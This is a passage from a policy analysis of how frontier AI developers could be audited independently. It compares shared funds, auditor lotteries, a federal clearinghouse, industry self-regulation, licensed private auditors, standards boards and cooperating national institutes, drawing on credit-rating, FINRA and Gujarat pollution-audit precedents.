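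| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | No fee; free use of Anthropic's AI | Extensive internal data and interviews, but not unrestricted | Anthropic could redact non-public information | METR; Bot Mutiny; Lorica |

None of these evaluators took a fee, and all needed the company's agreement to start work. METR gave companies similar control in an earlier exercise with several developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by letting each participant approve which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

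A Gujarati auditor had nearly the opposite problem. The factory paid the auditor, but the auditor could measure the wastewater at the outlet, and the factory had no right to delete the reading from the report. For frontier AI, changing who pays would help most with auditors who charge fees, which may include many of the firms developers hire under the White House accord. Evaluators like METR would gain more from a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw.

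### One fund for every auditor

Under several proposals, AI companies would pay into a shared fund instead of paying their auditors directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for their financial audits.

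Six companies would therefore supply $60–300 million a year, at least six times CAISSI's budget. Calder and its rivals release 24 models a year, and two separate audits of each, at $1 million per audit, would cost $48 million. Even $60 million would cover that, so the shortage of qualified people would become a bigger problem than the shortage of money.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve their methods, rotate them between companies, and give them a protected way to report interference. Approving methods could undo some of the benefit if every assessor ended up using the same test.

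Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from the first TÜV, an inspection association that more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. The TÜV organizations have a long record of useful inspections, but one of them, TÜV Rheinland, also certified the breast implant maker PIP, so an auditor's respectable origin does not guarantee reliable audits.

The largest contributors could also still put pressure on a voluntary fund. Suppose Calder contributes $50 million to a fund of $180 million and then threatens to leave after a harsh report. If it left, the fund would lose 28% of its income and might have to cut payments to every assessor, including those who had never examined Calder. Before the fund existed, Calder could threaten only its own auditor. A compulsory levy would remove this threat, but politicians could then change the levy.

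### A federal clearinghouse

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary, and help finance them from fees that companies opt into. They object that safety claims about AI now rest on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select.

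They also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that partisan influence over them is growing. They see this as a reason for agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing the technical work themselves. That would keep a president one step removed from the test results. But a president who could influence the clearinghouse could still affect which auditors qualify and which companies they examine, and CAISSI's recent history gives real grounds for this concern.

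A second difficulty is that the fee is opt-in. The companies most willing to accept an auditor they did not choose are probably those with the least to hide. If Calder can stay out and hire its own auditor, the clearinghouse will do little about the auditor shopping it is meant to stop. Customers or insurers could press Calder to join by refusing to rely on audits from outside the system.

### The Senate voted for this in 2010

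American lawmakers came close to creating a central body to choose which agency rates a security. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. The amendment covered the first rating of structured products such as mortgage-backed securities, where ratings had failed most badly.

A new board under the SEC would have chosen the agency for each first rating, at random or by a formula that could reward accuracy. Investors' representatives would have held most of the board's seats. The issuer would still have paid for the first rating and could have bought more afterward, but it could no longer have avoided an agency it expected to be strict.

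The amendment was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final law required the SEC to study the idea, and to create an assignment system only if it judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC recommended a public roundtable in its December 2012 report to Congress and held one in May 2013, but it never set up the board.

The law gave the SEC wide discretion, which made it easy to do nothing, but opponents also had substantive arguments. An agency with a guaranteed flow of work might have less reason to improve its methods. Investors might mistake an assigned rating for an official endorsement, even though the amendment required a disclaimer. And a board that wanted to reward accurate agencies would have had to wait years for enough loans to default. The opponents included the rating agencies, which stood to lose their ability to compete for these clients.

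Two of these objections apply more strongly to AI. A clearinghouse would have far less evidence about which auditors are accurate, since AI has no equivalent of a default rate. Customers may also take "assigned by a federal body" to mean "safe." The worry about guaranteed work is weaker for now, because good AI evaluators already have more requests than they can handle.

The SEC's existing alternative required issuers of structured products to let other rating agencies see the data they gave to the agency they hired, so that a rival could publish its own rating. Few agencies did, because nobody paid them to. AI developers could similarly give a second evaluator the data they gave the first, but someone would have to fund the second evaluation.

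### Where a lottery leaves the power

A hypothetical example suggests that a central assigner can remove auditors' dependence on clients but can also move the danger to the assigner. Suppose there are five auditors, one of them lenient. If companies choose their own auditors, those that shop around always find the lenient one, and the others pick a strict one. A captured assigner would send every company to the lenient one.

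| Who picks the auditor | Chance that Calder gets the lenient auditor | Average number of lenient audits among six companies | Chance that all six are lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, and all six shop | 100% | 6 | 100% |
| Companies, and only Calder shops | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| An honest lottery | 20% | 1.2 | 0.006% |
| A lottery with a 10% chance of capture | 28% | 1.7 | 10% |

If every company shops, even a fairly unreliable assigner is a great improvement. If only Calder shops, the lottery slightly increases the number of lenient audits, because it sometimes sends an honest company to the lenient auditor. The lottery may still be worthwhile, because the company that shops probably has the most to hide, and its chance of an easy audit falls from 100% to 28%. However, the lottery also brings a 10% chance that all six companies get an easy audit in the same year.

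An assigner could reduce that chance by drawing lots in public, so that nobody could be bribed to pick a particular auditor. Power would then lie with whoever decides which auditors enter the draw, what they earn, and which have conflicts of interest. If the clearinghouse makes all these decisions, a captured clearinghouse could run a fair draw but admit only lenient auditors to it. A separate accreditor would make this harder, though it would add another body that could fail.

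Assigning auditors by lottery also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and so many wanted to join that the researchers had to ration the work. OpenAI named one outside tester for GPT-6 Astra's dangerous biology capabilities. If only one or two organizations can do the work, Calder will know in advance who will audit it, and a conflict of interest could leave no auditor available.

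The repeat checks would be easier to introduce first. In Gujarat, the colleges that checked the auditors' work never competed with them for these factories' business. UK AISI could play a similar role by repeating one in five of the private auditors' tests, chosen at random after the auditors had submitted their results, as long as the developers could not refuse it access.

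## Which arrangements guard against both weak and captured auditing?

A lottery and repeat checks need an institution to run them, and that institution can fail too. Lawmakers, executives and researchers have proposed five main arrangements for auditing AI. They differ in who examines Calder's model, who can stop its release, and who would notice if the examiner did a bad job.

### One public examiner

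*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only one would have the government do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside Calder to test its model before Calder used it internally and before release. The model would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block it. The sponsors also promise due process and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

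Calder could not choose a lenient examiner under this bill. But one department would set the standard, run the tests and decide on the release, so pressure on its leaders could affect all three. CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House, which PBS News covered, is already a channel for such pressure. The secretary would also get emergency powers almost at once, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without the new tests that should inform the decision.

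The MONITOR Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would separate testing from approval. Calder would need the government's approval before release, but independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do the testing. One careless IVO would affect only its own clients, though a captured approval office could still approve models from all six companies without proper scrutiny. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June for a similar division, in which third parties would test models and unsafe ones could be blocked, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

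The FRONTIER Act also relies on IVOs, but has no approval requirement and no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the July version would work for the largest developers:

1. A new Commerce Department official licenses the IVOs.
2. Each very large developer hires one, which can see unredacted records at any time.
3. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.
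4. The secretary can suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days, renewable, on a full one.
5. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

The auditor issues the warning, but a political appointee decides how to respond. The July version made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophe. If the secretary ignored a correct warning, no other agency could step in. That version also barred states from adding similar duties of their own. The November revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, so a state might act where the secretary would not.

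FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office check the auditors (IVOs) by reporting every year on whether they were independent of the AI industry. Congress would receive every order the secretary issued, but the summary mentions no duty to tell Congress about warnings the secretary rejected.

The July thresholds also left a gap. A developer needed a yearly audit only if it had both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a permanent IVO, the figures were $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A startup that had spent $5 billion on training but had not sold anything would need neither an audit nor a permanent IVO.

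### An industry body like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-run body for AI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms have to join and pay fees. FINRA writes rules, examines the firms' records, and fines or expels firms that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules and can overturn the penalties.

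An AI version of FINRA could charge Calder and its rivals enough to hire examiners at industry salaries, but its power to stop a release might be weaker. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't put a company out of business on its own. An AI body might likewise have to wait for a government agency to confirm its order while Calder's model stayed on sale.

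FINRA has had serious failures. Allen Stanford ran a $7 billion fraud by selling certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, partly through an American brokerage that FINRA's predecessor oversaw. A special committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had warned the regulator about the certificates from 2003 to 2005. Some staff had doubted that they had authority over the certificates. The SEC, which oversees FINRA, had suspected Stanford since 1997 but did not sue him until 2009. Capture isn't needed to explain either regulator's failure.

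FINRA has also been fairly tolerant of individual offenders. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about half of advisers kept their jobs after an offense. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. The study was possible because FINRA publishes disciplinary histories in BrokerCheck, a free database. Few of the AI arrangements would give outsiders as much information about individual auditors.

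The comparison with AI is weakest on the number of members. FINRA can lose a typical member without much effect on its budget. A body with six members would depend heavily on each one, and those members would know more about frontier AI than almost anyone it could hire. But the six companies in the White House accord have already agreed to set standards together, and a FINRA for AI would at least add examiners and penalties.

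### Licensed private auditors

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that private regulators compete for clients. Governments would set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to work out how. Each company would have to hire one. Calder could pick the regulator whose methods suited it best, but the government would revoke the license of any regulator whose clients didn't achieve the required outcomes.

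Licensing private regulators should work best where the government can measure the outcome. With self-driving cars, it can count crashes and see which regulator's clients crash too often. But a careless regulator of frontier AI might keep its license for years, because the government can't count the attacks that a language model might one day make possible.

The government also has to reward private regulators for the right behavior. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modeled a market of such regulators in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior can backfire, because companies adjust to how hard the regulators look, and the regulators then gain little from better methods. They recommend paying regulators unless they miss a danger they should have caught, though this still requires someone to discover the misses.

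California's SB 813 adopts the licensing but leaves out the compulsion. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. These are the main rules on conflicts and payment:

- The agency has to consider how an IVO manages conflicts of interest, including by "ensuring financial relationships do not impact the judgment and decisionmaking of the IVO."
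- It also has to consider the IVO's independence, which includes "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed or its affiliates."
- An auditor with this status "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates." It may not accept terms that "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results."

The payment rule would stop Calder from promising its auditor a bonus for a passing grade, but Calder could still hire a more lenient auditor next year. Gujarat removed that pressure on auditors by assigning them to factories.

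SB 813 also states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California, so an IVO has no power to stop a release. Calder's main legal reason to buy an audit is that it could help in court, where an audit that follows the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

The state can suspend an IVO for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but not on what it found at its clients. The agency could therefore learn that Calder's auditor had a new sponsor, but not that the auditor had passed every model it examined. The companion law, AB 1405, adds a registry of auditors, but a registry alone can't show which auditors judge well.

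Illinois lawmakers went further with SB 315, which they passed in May 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers of large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would need an independent compliance audit every year. The report has to disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor has to sign it. A signature makes it easier to trace bad work to a person, which matters because studies of accounting found that auditors who fail one audit tend to fail others. But the audit mainly checks whether a developer has complied with the law, and the law lets developers write their own safety frameworks, so Calder might pass by following a weak one.

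Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework goes further, proposing that an independent evaluator see unredacted risk reports and publish a review of them, including whether the public version's redactions were appropriate. The framework also suggests using government money or a common fund to keep evaluators independent of any one developer. However, it would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential information, so outsiders could face the same problem as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

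### A standards board above the auditors

If every auditor uses its own methods, a customer can't tell whether Calder's pass means as much as a rival's. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing more standards can make matters worse, because inconsistent ones accumulate and companies ignore them. It proposes a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods as AI changes.

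Calder would still have its own auditor, but the auditor would follow the board's methods. The board could not stop a release unless a law gave it that power. In the simplest version, the auditor would refuse to sign, and Calder would suffer only if a regulator, customer or insurer insisted on a signature. Someone also has to supervise the board, as the SEC supervises the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

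A board can correct a bad method everywhere at once, but until it does, every auditor may repeat the same mistake. Suppose a flaw in the chemistry test goes unnoticed for six months, and the board then takes a year to approve a new test. Calder and its rivals release 24 models a year, so 36 models would go through the flawed test. An emergency procedure that took one month would reduce the number to 14.

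An earlier version of SB 813 would have created such a board, a seven-member commission with seats for AI businesses, an academic, a workers' representative and the state attorney general, among others. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field where people use AI. It also worried that the commission's standards could end up binding companies without the public comment and court review that normal regulations get.

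The governor would have appointed five of the seven members. The advocacy group Encode wanted the legislature to choose some of them so that no branch had too much influence, and the bill's author agreed to give legislative leaders two appointments.

The final law replaced the commission with an existing state agency, advised by groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This should bring in more expertise, which addresses the Chamber's first objection. But the agency answers to the governor, so the change also undid the compromise Encode had won.

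### National bodies that share their work

National institutes could also test the same models separately and compare results. An international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, has run joint testing exercises. Its American and British members worked together on pre-release tests of a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 that year.

Sharing a test is safer than accepting another country's result. If Britain gives Japan its chemistry test for AI models, Japanese testers can run it themselves and may notice an odd score. Accepting Britain's result would save Japan that work, but Japan would also be accepting any mistake in it, as foreign regulators did when they relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

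The network cannot stop a release, and each member has only the powers its government gives it. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, needs permission from developers and, in practice, sometimes from Washington. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether the Trump administration's unpublished framework for frontier models prevents companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

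The European Union divides the work by subject. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. It can evaluate Calder's model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can fine Calder and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But Calder does not need approval before release, so Europeans might already be using a dangerous model when the Commission acts. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to serious risks, and EU courts can review the fines.

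Notified bodies, the mostly private certifiers that already assess medical devices, will have the separate role of examining some AI products, including certain medical devices and biometric systems. Developers will check their own compliance for most other high-risk uses, such as hiring software.

Because of this division, a bad certifier would not corrupt the AI Office's review of Calder's model. But a medical device built on that model would depend on both the certifier and the AI Office. The certifier might assume that the AI Office had tested the model for dangerous errors, while the AI Office might leave medical errors to the certifier. As with Stanford's certificates, a danger could go unchecked because each overseer had only part of the job.

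### How the five compare

The ratings below are judgments based on how similar bodies have performed. They assume a typical version of each arrangement without extra safeguards. "High" means the failure is fairly likely and could affect most of the six developers before anyone corrects it. The first row describes government testing of the kind in the SAFE AI Act. MONITOR and FRONTIER fall between the first and third rows because private auditors do the tests but one department controls the response.

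| Arrangement | Error | Capture | Outage | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public examiner | High: one flawed test could pass every company | High: political leaders control its budget and staff | High: nobody else could take over quickly | Medium: few developers, but many models to test before internal use |
| Industry-run body | Medium: members know the systems well and the government can check, but all share one rulebook | High: six members supply the money and much of the expertise | Medium: fees avoid yearly budget fights, but there is no second body | Low: it can raise fees and pay industry salaries |
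| Licensed private auditors | Medium: methods can vary, but each company may have only one auditor | High: clients choose, pay and replace their auditors | Low: other auditors can take over clients | Medium: new firms can enter, but they compete for the same experts |
| Standards board over several auditors | Medium: the board spreads mistakes but can also correct them everywhere | Medium: common methods limit leniency, but clients may still choose the auditor | Low: auditors can keep using the last standards | Medium: auditors are scarce and revisions may be slow |
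| Cooperating national bodies | Medium: a second test may reveal a mistake, but accepting foreign results spreads it | Medium: no government runs them all, but one can cut off access | Medium: others can continue if they still have the models | Medium: sharing saves work, but each country needs its own specialists |

Error and capture deserve more weight than the other columns because they are harder to notice than an outage or a queue. This favors the last two arrangements, the only ones with no high rating for either. But neither a standards board nor an international network could currently stop an American developer from releasing a dangerous model at home. The SAFE AI Act would provide that power, but in the arrangement where a captured leader could do the most damage with it.

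### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Several safeguards could be added to any of the five arrangements, at very different costs.

Random re-audits have the strongest single study behind them, the experiment in Gujarat, although it tested them together with assigned auditors and better pay. Re-audits are also more likely to catch dishonest auditors the longer they continue. If an auditor carries out four dishonest audits a year and each has a 20% chance of being re-audited, the auditor has a 41% chance of avoiding a re-audit for one year, but only a 7% chance for three years. If re-audits expose only half of the dishonest audits they check, the chance of escaping detection for three years rises to 28%. Re-audits protect better against lying than against a flawed test that both audit teams use.

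Good evidence also supports *overlapping examinations*, in which two bodies examine the same risk at the same time. It comes from the American banks whose grades rose once their two supervisors began taking turns, and from the experiments with duplicate software.

Regulators can save money by having a second team repeat only the tests for the worst dangers. Suppose there are 24 audits a year, each costing $1 million, and weapons tests account for a fifth of that cost. Repeating every audit in full would cost $24 million a year, while repeating only the weapons tests would cost $4.8 million. The second team should build its own tests, which would raise the cost.

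Certificate Transparency's public logs have made it hard to keep a false website certificate secret. FINRA's BrokerCheck is a closer parallel, because it records judgments about people. It also shows why nobody should be able to delete entries quietly. Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase complaints from their records, and *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers with earlier erasures were about three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct.

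The July version of FRONTIER would require large developers to publish redacted reports of their yearly compliance audits. That would help outsiders compare auditors, although a public log is better at exposing missing reports than wrong ones.

The case for protected multi-year funding rests mostly on problems that arose without it, such as the scare over the CVE list of software flaws. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes the US testing center's funding as precarious and its offices as reportedly "crumbling," though it credits the center with rigorous evaluations. A June 2026 draft bill would have authorized $100 million a year for the center. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) put its appropriation at $15 million, while other accounts put its budget at $10 million.

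An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money. A compulsory levy would be steadier, but secure funding protects an examiner less well against a change of leaders than against closure. The PCAOB has such a levy, and the SEC still replaced most of its board.

A plan for handing over work has the least direct evidence. After the DigiNotar hack, other certificate authorities replaced its certificates within weeks, but they already had the staff and systems to do so. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body that plans to close must warn its clients a year ahead, and its certificates can stay valid for nine months if another notified body accepts responsibility for them in writing. This works only if another body has the capacity to take on the work, and the EU lacked that capacity when it tightened its rules for medical devices.

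An AI auditor would have to give its successor its test files, its results and a record of what it never managed to examine, as well as its client list. SB 813 requires IVOs to keep the unredacted versions of their yearly reports for five years, but it does not specify who would hold them if the IVO closed.
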